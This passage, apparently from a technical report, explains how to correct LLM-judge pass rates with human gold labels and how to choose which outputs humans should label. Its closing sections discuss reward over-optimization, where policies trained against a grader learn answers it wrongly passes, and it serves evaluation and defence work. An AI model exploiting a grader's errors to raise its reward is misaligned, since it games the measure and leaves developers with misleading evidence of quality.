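At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and with a well-chosen λ it is at least as precise as the human labels alone. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best λ is close to the share of good answers among those the grader passes minus the share among those it fails. Here that is 117/138 − 13/62, or 0.64. Adjusting for the limited number of graded answers lowers λ to 0.63, which gives an estimate of 65.6%.

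The results for the example are:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Human labels giving the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 70.0% | 0.5 | not comparable (biased) |
| Human labels alone | 65.0% | 3.3 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 66.7% | 4.3 | 119 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 66.0% | 2.9 | 262 |
| PPI++ | 65.6% | 2.6 | 319 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is exactly right only because the grader's sensitivity and specificity in the invented sample equal their true values. Its standard error is the largest of the four unbiased or nearly unbiased methods, and larger than that from using the 200 human labels alone, because it uses the gold sample only to estimate sensitivity and specificity and ignores how many good and bad answers the sample contains.

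*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ranking of the three corrections holds in large samples for any imperfect grader that is better than chance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a well-tuned PPI++ achieves the best possible precision. In the paper's simulations with 2,000 answers and 20, 100 or 200 gold labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

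They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge three pairs of models, each with 414 to 494 votes, and treated a random tenth of the votes as the gold sample. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval around the judge's raw score never contained the true win rate.

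But by the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The corrections removed the judges' bias, but the judges seem to have added no precision, because their *J* on these pairs was low, ranging from 0.14 to 0.46.

### Where the gold sample has to come from

These margins of error assume that the gold sample is random and comes from the same population as the answers the estimate covers. Random means that an answer's chance of being labelled doesn't depend on its quality or on the grader's verdict. Answers that annotators found interesting, or that users complained about, aren't a random sample. A developer can choose to label some kinds of answer more often, but then has to know each answer's chance of being labelled and weight the labels accordingly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that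 most uses of these methods in AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the labels already collected.

The gold labels must also be new to the grader. If the developers tuned its prompt on them, the correction will probably be too small.

The gold sample and the answers being graded should come from the same population, but this requirement is easy to break during training because the policy keeps changing. How much this matters depends on what has changed. Suppose the gold sample comes from an earlier policy that gave good answers only half the time, while the grader's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9 and 0.7. The grader passed 60% of the earlier answers, so its mean error was +10 points. Subtracting 10 points from the current pass rate of 70% gives 60%, although the true share of good answers is 66.7%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 66.7% because the only rates it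 takes from the gold sample are sensitivity and specificity, which have not changed. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for preferring Rogan-Gladen despite its wider intervals, and they confirmed the result by simulation.

Now suppose that the new policy's bad answers are more convincing, so the grader passes half of them instead of 30%. Its pass rate is then 0.5 + 0.4θ, and a pass rate of 70% means that only 50% of the answers are good. Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates would still give 66.7%. The unexpected passes raise the pass rate by 10 points, and dividing by the old *J* of 0.6 turns this into an error of 16.7 points. A drop this large is realistic, since one grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey lost far more specificity when it went from grading a weak model's answers to grading a stronger one's.

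*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse their ranking. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. In biology, one judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models there ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In math, where the judge's *J* was 0.40 and 0.52, the corrections worked fairly well.

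In Fiedler's simulations, sharing error rates between models could also do more harm than making no correction. In one setting, two models truly differed by 5 points and the judge's *J* on the first was 0.3. Once its *J* on the second reached 0.6, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and its intervals missed the truth more often. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models shouldn't share error rates. If it includes zero, sharing may still be wrong, because a small gold sample can easily miss a difference that matters. The same test applies to two versions of one policy, and it requires some gold labels from each.

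### What goes wrong with very small samples

PPI++ is supposed to be at least as precise as the human labels alone, but the guarantee holds only in large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens in small ones. The gold labels have to provide both the human average and the weight λ, and an error in λ adds noise to the estimate. When scores follow a normal distribution, PPI++ beats the human labels only if the correlation between the grader's scores and theirs is greater than

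1/√(*m* − 2)

To improve the estimate, the grader's scores must have a correlation with the human labels above 0.24 when there are 20 labels, and above 0.07 when there are 200. These thresholds are low, but a nearly useless grader makes the estimate slightly worse.

The margin of error is a bigger problem because the usual calculation treats λ as if it had been known in advance. It therefore always gives PPI++ a narrower interval than the gold labels alone, even when the PPI++ estimate is less precise. In an experiment on protein data with 20 gold labels and a strong correlation of 0.81, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the gold labels alone.

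Cross-fitting corrects this by splitting the gold sample in half, using one half to choose λ and the other to make the estimate, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. This makes the estimate unbiased, and in the protein experiment its intervals contained the true value as often as those from gold labels alone. But it raises the required correlation to 1/√(*m*/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels.

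*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a free software package that does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo chose this minimum partly because, in simulations, limiting false findings without missing real ones was hardest at about that size. Earlier work had also found that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. The package's main comparison also requires at least 50 graded items. With only 15 labels, the margin on a corrected result is usually too wide for most decisions. For a true share of 66.7%, 15 human labels alone give a margin of about ±24 percentage points.

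Another approach for small samples accepts a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of bad answers and the grader's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the gold sample makes plausible. This prevents a few odd labels from producing an absurd estimate of the grader, but the result is biased if the true error rates fall outside the range. On simulated and real evaluation data, the method reduced mean squared error, which counts both bias and random error, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that allowed different error rates for different levels of grader confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels.

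### Sample size and power

The benefit of a grader depends mainly on *R*², the squared correlation between its scores and human labels. It is 0 if the grader's scores tell us nothing about the human labels and 1 if they predict them perfectly. For pass-or-fail verdicts,

*R*² = θ(1 − θ)*J*² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

For the grader in the example, this is 0.222 × 0.36/0.21, or 0.38. If people label *m* answers out of *N* that the grader has scored, the result is as precise as one from

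*m* / (1 − *R*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

human labels alone, assuming a well-chosen λ.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to plan two-stage studies. The grader scores every answer, and then people label a random subset. The final estimate uses the grader's scores to predict the human label for each answer, then corrects for the differences between the human labels and the predictions on the labelled answers. Because the investigator sets each answer's chance of getting a human label, the estimate stays valid even if the predictions are poor.

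Suppose a study would need 200 human labels without a grader, and *R*² is 0.7. If the grader scores 2,000 answers, the study needs 65 human labels. If it scores only 400, the study needs about 93. Scoring more answers can't reduce the number of human labels below 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60. With a weak grader, scoring more answers hardly helps. If *R*² is 0.1 and a study would need 100 human labels without a grader, doubling the graded answers from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed from 95 to 92.

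The formula requires a value for *R*² before the study begins. This value usually comes from a pilot, which can overestimate it. If a developer plans on 0.7 and collects 65 labels, but the true *R*² is 0.38, the result is only as precise as one from about 103 human labels, about half the target.

Here are the gold labels needed for several margins of error when about two thirds of the answers are good and the grader has scored 10,000:

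| 95% margin of error | Human labels alone | With the example grader (*R*² = 0.38) | With a better grader (*R*² = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 86 | 54 | 26 |
| ±5 points | 342 | 215 | 105 |
| ±3 points | 949 | 610 | 305 |
| ±2 points | 2,135 | 1,439 | 753 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many human labels, and grading more answers with the same grader does little to change that.

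Comparing two policies takes even more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 66.7% to 71.7%, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, a developer needs about 1,340 human labels on each policy's answers. If the example grader also judges 10,000 answers from each policy, the number falls to about 870. With 200 human labels per policy, the chance of detecting the improvement, called the test's power, is about 19% without the grader and 28% with it. These figures treat the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing answers to the same prompts can take fewer labels, because some prompts are harder for both policies.

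Testing raw grader scores avoids the labelling but finds differences that don't exist. In Arawjo's simulations, high agreement with humans didn't reliably prevent these false findings. On ratings from 1 to 5, they were most frequent when widely used agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect", and fell to the expected rate only above 0.99. This is probably because a grader's remaining systematic bias is easier to detect when its random error is small, and the bias then appears in the test as a real difference. With pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement made false findings rarer but didn't eliminate them.

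Arawjo applied prediction-powered inference to nine common statistical tests and checked each in 2,046 simulated situations where no real difference existed. The corrected tests kept false positives close to the intended rate when the items to label were chosen at random, but did worse when they weren't. At an *R*² of 0.4, adding the judge's scores helped about as much as collecting 50% more human labels. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when *R*² is about 0.4 or higher, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The example grader, which has a sensitivity of 0.9, falls just short of 0.4.

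### The limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels. The proof has two parts. First, for pass-or-fail scores and a random gold sample, they showed that no unbiased method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. Even with unlimited graded answers, the gold labels are then worth at most 1/(1 − *R*²) times their number. They then showed that *R*² is at most 0.5 if

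50% ≤ agreement between judge and people ≤ share of good answers

so the multiplier is at most 2.

Suppose, for example, that a policy gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the grader agrees with people on 90% of them. The grader then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. If those mistakes are passing all 100 bad answers, it passes everything and its verdicts give no information. In the best case, it catches all 100 bad answers but also fails 100 good ones, so only half its fails are right. *R*² is then 0.44, which makes each human label worth 1.8 labels used without the grader. If the grader's mistakes still equal the bad answers in number as the policy approaches perfection, the best case approaches 2.

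The limit of 2 therefore applies when the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the policy. If the grader makes half as many, the multiplier can reach 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, 20. Graders may be this accurate where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialized grader. Early in training, a policy may also make far more mistakes than its grader. The example grader agrees with people on 83% of answers, while the policy is right on 67%, so the limit doesn't apply, but the multiplier is still only about 1.6. If the policy improved to 90% and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the multiplier would fall to about 1.3.

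Dorner and colleagues found similar savings in practice. They used answer keys for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and expert preferences for MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the best possible multiplier stayed below 2 except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Savings improved when judges reported probabilities instead, but the multiplier was still below 2 for models that were better than the judge or only slightly worse. The earlier studies they reviewed rarely found gains above 50%. Grouping the answers and correcting each group separately can get around the exact limit, but in their tests with the newest models, this method rarely saved more than half of the labels that ordinary grouped sampling would need.

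Better models haven't removed the problem for matters of taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences between chatbot answers. If each side wins half the time and the judge's errors are evenly balanced, that gives an *R*² of 0.13, so the judge could save at most about 13% of the human labels.

Ordinary agreement is again a poor guide to how many human labels a judge saves. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with people on almost any share of answers below 100% and still save no labels, even if its average score is exactly right. For example, if 90% of answers are good and the judge passes a random 90%, it agrees with people on 82% of answers, but its *R*² is zero, so it saves no labels.

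Lee and colleagues compared human labels with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which has a stricter requirement. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach at least 85% on both before the correction can beat the same number of human labels, even with unlimited graded answers and a true share of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this requirement, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for the judge.

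### A corrected average leaves the rewards unchanged

All of these methods estimate an average. In the example, they show that about 1,000 of the 7,000 passed answers are bad, but not which ones. During training, each of those bad answers still receives the reward for a pass.

Applying the correction to each reward separately wouldn't change what the policy learns. Rogan-Gladen would turn a pass from 1 into 1.17 and a fail from 0 into −0.5, while prediction-powered inference would subtract 0.04 from both. GRPO cancels either change when it standardizes the scores within each group, so every answer keeps the same advantage. The developer has to change the grader's verdicts on particular answers instead.

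## Which outputs should humans label?

People label graded answers to measure how often the grader is wrong and to find particular mistakes for developers to fix. A random sample is good for measurement but finds mistakes slowly. If a grader is wrong on 7.5% of answers, labeling 300 random answers turns up only about 22 mistakes. Auditors can find more by looking where they expect the grader to fail, but that sample doesn't represent the full set of answers, so its error rate may be far from the grader's overall rate.

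| Design | Answers drawn | Good for | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Any answer, with equal chance | Overall error rate | Gives few labels for rare kinds of answer |
| Stratified by verdict, topic or confidence | A random sample from each group | Error rate in each group | Distorts the overall rate unless weighted |
| Lowest confidence | Answers the grader is least sure about | Finding borderline mistakes | Misses confident mistakes |
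| Disagreement between graders | Answers on which two graders differ | Telling which grader is more accurate | Misses mistakes that both make |
| Highest reward | The best-scoring answers | Finding bad answers that training would reinforce | Misses good answers with low scores |
| Active selection | Answers on which a second model predicts a mistake | Finding more mistakes of a known kind | Tends to miss new kinds of mistake |
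| Hand-built difficult cases | Answers written to test a suspected fault | Confirming that the fault exists | Gives no idea how common it is |

### Inclusion probabilities and weights

Suppose a grader has judged 10,000 answers. It accepted 9,000, of which 450 (5%) are bad, and rejected 1,000, of which 300 (30%) are good. Its overall error rate is therefore 7.5%.

Mistakes are more common among the rejected answers, so a developer has people label 150 rejected answers and 150 accepted ones. They find 45 mistakes among the rejected answers and 8 among the accepted ones. That makes 53 mistakes in 300 answers, or 17.7%, which is more than twice the true rate. Even if every label is right, this figure is too high because rejected answers make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all answers.

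To correct this, the developer needs each answer's inclusion probability, which is the chance that the design selects it for labelling. Here it is 1 in 60 for an accepted answer and 1 in 6.67 for a rejected one. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, divides each result by its inclusion probability. Each labelled accepted answer then stands for 60 answers, and each rejected one for 6.67:

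error rate = (8 × 60 + 45 × 6.67) / 10,000 = 7.8%

The remaining difference from 7.5% is due to chance.

Leaving out the weights distorts the false positive rate even more. The grader accepts 450 of the 1,150 bad answers, or 39%. In the sample, it accepted 8 of the 113 bad answers, so the unweighted estimate is 7%. The weighted estimate is 41%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that research on medical tests has long dealt with the same problem, known there as verification bias.

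Weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of being selected. If people label all 1,000 rejected answers and none of the 9,000 accepted ones, they learn that the grader wrongly rejected 300. Its overall error rate could still be anywhere from 3%, if every accepted answer is good, to 93%, if every one is bad. Always labeling the 300 answers on which the grader is least confident creates the same problem. A developer can avoid it by sampling at random, with some chance of selection for every answer and a higher chance for those on which the grader is less confident.

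Very small selection chances can also distort the estimate. If an answer had a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection, a single mistake on it counts as 1,000 mistakes and adds 10 points to the estimate. Designs that favour hard cases therefore usually set aside some labels for answers chosen purely at random.

### A stratified example with 300 labels

Stratified sampling divides the answers into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The simplest way to split the labels is in proportion to the size of the strata, which gives 270 labels to accepted answers and 30 to rejected ones. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, also takes account of how much the results vary within each stratum. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, it gives the most precise overall average for a fixed number of labels:

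labels for a stratum ∝ size of the stratum × standard deviation within it

For an error rate *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.218 for the accepted answers and 0.458 for the rejected ones. Multiplying by 9,000 and 1,000 gives 1,962 and 458, so the rejected answers should get 19% of the labels, or 57. The standard error of the weighted estimate is then

√(0.9² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 243 + 0.1² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 57) = 1.40 percentage points

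The table compares four designs by the standard errors they give, in percentage points:

| Design | Labels on accepted and rejected answers | Overall error rate | Error rate among accepted | Error rate among rejected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 270 and 30 | 1.52 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Proportional strata | 270 and 30 | 1.46 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Neyman strata | 243 and 57 | 1.40 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
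| Equal strata | 150 and 150 | 1.64 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 8.6 |

Stratifying improves the estimate of the overall error rate only slightly. With the best split, 300 labels give about the same precision as 355 random ones, and an equal split is less precise than not stratifying. The main benefit is a usable estimate for each stratum. With a random sample, the 95% margin on the error rate among rejected answers is about ±16 points, which is too wide to tell a 15% error rate from a 45% one. Splitting the labels equally across strata reduces the margin to about ±7 points.

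The estimate of the false positive rate improves more than that of the overall error rate, from 8.3 to 6.9, because the developer already knows how many answers the grader accepted. Someone who has drawn a simple random sample can get most of this gain afterwards by weighting the labels to match the known numbers of accepted and rejected answers. This is close to how the correction formulas for a grader's pass rate work. Moving labels to the rejected answers doesn't help here, because most of the uncertainty comes from the few bad answers among the accepted ones.

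Strata can also be topics. If the answers fall into ten topics of equal size and each gets 30 labels, the standard error for a typical topic is about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice a topic with a 30% error rate but not one with 12%.

The measured gains are about as modest as those in the example. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates a model's performance after grouping its outputs by a measure of uncertainty. Proportional strata reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of its value under uniform random sampling, and an approximate Neyman split reduced it to 83.7%, compared with 92% and 84% for the invented grader. Kim calculates that stratifying can save up to 12.9% of human labels, but only if the grader predicts human ratings very well in one stratum (an *R*² of 0.8) and badly in another (0.1).

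A bad split of labels across strata can increase the error much more than a good one reduces it. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, using the answer key in place of human labels. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points for an equal split, 2.46 for a proportional split and 2.41 for a Neyman split based on the true standard deviations. They didn't simulate simple random sampling, but the usual formula gives an error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was only about as precise as 75 random labels. It did so badly because it gave a full share of the labels to some confidence bands that held very few answers.

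Confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this kind of sampling, because it only sorts the answers into groups, and the random draw within each group keeps the estimate unbiased. Sorting makes the estimate more precise if the groups have different error rates.

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations before anyone has labelled the answers, so a developer could guess them from the grader's scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tried this on several datasets with human verdicts and found that it helped only where the scores tracked how much the human verdicts varied. In one dataset, human verdicts didn't vary at all in the five lowest-scoring strata, so one label in each would have been as informative as fifty. In another, people approved of only 77% of the items in the highest-scoring stratum. A developer who had assumed that people would approve of nearly all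 of those items would have labelled too few of them.

Running a pilot first is safer. Choi and colleagues drew 10 answers from each stratum and used the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels among the strata. They added half a correct answer and half an incorrect one to each stratum's pilot counts, because a stratum with no mistakes in 10 labels would otherwise seem to have no variation. Averaging the two rounds can bias the result, because the pilot affects how many more labels each stratum gets. They therefore counted the pilot answers as labeled and used only the second round to estimate the rest of each stratum.

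Stratifying by the grader's verdict is the practical substitute for stratifying by whether an answer is truly good or bad, which would be ideal for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues, in their work on the Rogan-Gladen correction, use a pilot to decide how to divide the labels between good and bad answers. But nobody knows which answers are bad until someone has labelled them. For the invented grader, the best split of 300 labels includes about 78 bad answers, and finding that many by random draw would take nearly 680 labels.

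### Looking for mistakes

Asking people to check the answers the grader is least confident about works only if its confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known odds. A GPT-5.6 model read a description of each die, predicted the results of 100 rolls and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 91 when the description gave no information about the odds and 0.4 when the model read only that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Choosing the lowest-confidence dice to check was no better than choosing at random.

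A grader can also be uncertain because people disagree, and more labels won't resolve that disagreement. Lail used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled how each pair of sentences was related, to separate this cause of uncertainty from the grader's lack of knowledge. The task was to predict how the human labels would divide, and each method chose a tenth of the items for further labelling. Ranking items by the grader's estimated lack of knowledge reduced prediction error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for ranking by its total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels reduced it by 14.3, so most of the gain was available without modelling the grader's uncertainty.

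Borderline cases may also be a poor choice for human labelling. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a tool that ranks CVs for a selection committee. In its first version, the committee labelled the CV whose score was closest to the cut-off. In simulations with budgets of 12 to 120 labels, this rule selected only one top-tier CV, and 82% of the CVs it selected were irrelevant. However, the tool never dropped a relevant CV under this rule, whereas it lost 3% to 4% of them with random labelling. For a grader, the equivalent risk is that people spend their time on mediocre answers near the pass mark and never see the grader's confident mistakes.

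Disagreement between two graders is a good guide if the aim is to choose between them. When both give pass-or-fail verdicts and they differ, exactly one is right, and answers on which they agree can't affect which is more accurate. Suppose they differ on 1,200 of 10,000 answers. People label a random 100 of these and side with grader A on 60 and grader B on 40. A's accuracy is then higher by

12% × (60% − 40%) = 2.4 points

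The standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with about 3.5 for 100 labels on randomly chosen answers, because only about 12 of those would fall on disagreements. But labeling only the disagreements doesn't show how accurate either grader is overall. If both graders accept the same bad answers, perhaps because they share a bias, the human labelers will never see those answers.

Sampling the highest-scoring answers targets the mistakes that matter most in training, because these answers get the largest advantages and are the most likely to be overrated. A reward model's scores are only comparable between answers to the same prompt, so it makes sense to take the top answer to each prompt instead of the top scores overall. This sample can be used to estimate what share of the top answers are bad, but not the false positive rate, which also depends on the bad answers that scored low. It also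 contains no false negatives.

Hand-built cases are best for testing whether a grader has a suspected flaw. The model-written answers that Mu and colleagues used to tune OpenAI's safety grader were partly of this kind. RM-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed correct choice for each pair of answers, includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more impressive style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, was right on 92.1% of the easy pairs, 80.0% of the normal ones and 54.0% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 92%, depending on the mix of pairs. Another model, with 27 billion parameters, was right on only 42.1% of the hard pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so this model must have been systematically favouring style over substance. An auditor would still need a random sample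 of the policy's answers to find out how often such pairs arise.

### Direct comparisons of sampling designs

The largest comparison found little difference between designs. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied what happens when social scientists use language models to label texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one that followed from human labels or, for a few tasks, from objectively known labels.

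They compared three ways of choosing which texts people should label: simple random sampling, taking the texts on which the model stated the lowest confidence, and active selection. For active selection, they trained a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, then sampled texts in proportion to their predicted chance of a mistake, keeping 10% of the sampling uniform. For a fixed number of human labels, the choice of method had "minimal impact" on how often the tests reached the wrong conclusion.

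How the researchers used the labels mattered far more. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the tests found a difference where the full set of human labels showed none. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised this to 30–38%. Statistical corrections brought the rate back down, but the tests then missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences.

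These results may understate how much targeted sampling can help a grader audit. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, probably including many of the hard cases that targeted designs would have chosen. The stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, so the low-confidence texts may have been fairly ordinary. The results may also understate the dangers of targeted sampling. The tests compared two groups of texts, and that comparison can stay accurate if a design shifts both groups' averages by the same amount, but a shift like that would bias an estimate of a grader's error rate.

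*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) looks for the most representative sample instead of the hardest cases. It draws 20 random candidate samples and measures how well the judge's scores agree with those of several other models in each one, which requires no human labels. People then label only the sample where this agreement is closest to the agreement on the full set of answers. The idea is that if the judge's agreement with other models is typical in a sample, its agreement with people probably will be too.

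The study tested how well 5 to 50 human labels could estimate an AI judge's correlation or agreement with the average human rating. It used five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, covering summaries, stories and medical texts. Compared with random selection, the method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. It also did better than drawing equal numbers of answers at each judge score. In the most expensive case, where experts were paid $500 an hour to check medical texts, 25 labels chosen by the method gave the same precision as 50 random ones and saved about $1,042.

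A developer who runs a single audit would see much less benefit. When Unell and colleagues averaged the errors over 40 trials, their method beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but in single trials it did better only 53.8% of the time. It beat random selection in 59% of single trials with 5 labels and in about half with 50. The method seems to help mainly by avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative sample, which is a greater risk when the sample is tiny. Unlike random selection, it doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. If the other models share the judge's biases, a sample can perfectly represent how much the models agree and still be unrepresentative of how people would rate the outputs. On the sets where the method did worse than random selection, Unell and colleagues found that agreement among models was a poor guide to agreement with people.

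Active selection has a clearer purpose when the goal is to correct a judge's verdicts. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) try to find which of a judge's choices between pairs of answers people would reverse. A small model learns from a few human labels which choices are likely to match people's, applies this evidence to similar pairs, and selects pairs that are still uncertain for people to label. After several rounds, the system keeps or reverses each of the judge's choices. Human preferences from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena serve as the standard.

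On coding questions, GPT-5.4's choices matched people's 63.9% of the time. With about 101 human labels, AURA raised this to 67.2%. Four simpler methods each used 590 labels and slightly lowered agreement. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which outputs to label, because the methods also differ in how they learn from the labels.

A separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge isolates the effect of choosing which pairs to label. Labels for the pairs that AURA chose improved accuracy by 3.33 points, and labels for random pairs improved it by 2.80. This advantage of about half a point may be partly chance, since the results for GPT-5.4 varied by 2 points from run to run. If it is real, it depends on a model that can already predict fairly well where the mistakes are. When Zhang and colleagues left the part of the system that represents the pairs untrained, random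 pairs did better, with a gain of 2.59 points against 1.17 for AURA's choices.

### Labels chosen to improve a grader

Zhang and colleagues used labels to correct a judge's existing verdicts. Developers can also use labels to train a better grader, and then it makes sense to concentrate the labelling on the grader's mistakes. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models from Skywork AI, is a large example. Its developers collected 40 million pairs of answers, mostly from public datasets, and trained the models on the best 26 million. People could check only a small fraction of the pairs, so the developers used the human labels to guide language models that labelled the rest.

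They did this in eight rounds. In each one, they trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on pairs labelled by people, the gold pairs. They then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to the ones it had found difficult. The number of similar pairs depended on *p*, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice:

8 if *p* ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up

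Each gold pair that the model got wrong brought in eight similar pairs. A pair that it got right with a probability of 0.6 brought in four, and one that it got right with a probability of 0.9 brought in one. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, before the next round began.

Liu and colleagues measured how much human labels in the first round improved a reward model's average benchmark score. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and filtering it with human labels raised it by 2.3. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who also had written guidance for each pair, a search engine and help from language models raised it by 3.2. These experiments began with randomly chosen pairs, so they show the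 value of careful labelling but not whether pairs near the model's mistakes are better to label than others.

Like the answers that Mu and colleagues used for tuning, these gold pairs can't provide a fair error rate for the finished grader. Liu and colleagues used them to choose the grader's training data, to give examples to the models that labelled that data, and to pick which version of the reward model to keep. They also checked progress after each round on a separate set of human-labelled pairs, and no step of the process depended on those results.

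## How quickly does a grader lose accuracy when a model is trained against it?

In controlled experiments, graders have lost much of their accuracy after anywhere from about a dozen to several hundred training steps. Researchers measure the loss by saving copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and scoring each checkpoint's answers with both the training grader and a separate reference not used in training. In these experiments, the reference is either a set of known answers or a stand-in gold judge. Over-optimization begins when the reference score stops rising with the grader's score. If the grader and the reference both give verdicts on the same answers, researchers can also track the grader's false positive rate.

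### Over-optimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this loss of accuracy at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, trained policies against the smaller models, and scored the policies with the larger one. The policies' scores from the larger model rose and then fell, while their scores from the smaller models kept rising.

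They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. To compute it, we take answers from the new policy, find how many times likelier each one is under the new policy than under the starting policy, and average the logarithms. For reinforcement learning, the stand-in's score fitted the formula

gain in quality = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α describes how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the grader's errors catch up with it. The gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. When nothing held the policy back, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to them. If both patterns held that far, a policy that peaked at step 100 would have lost its whole gain by about step 270.

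Reward models that were larger or trained on more data led to better policies, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but in these experiments the penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't change the relationship between quality and distance.

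Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better than average, and one that scores 10 points above average is 5 points better. Quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. So the errors must have followed some other pattern, and most likely they got worse as the policy's answers changed.

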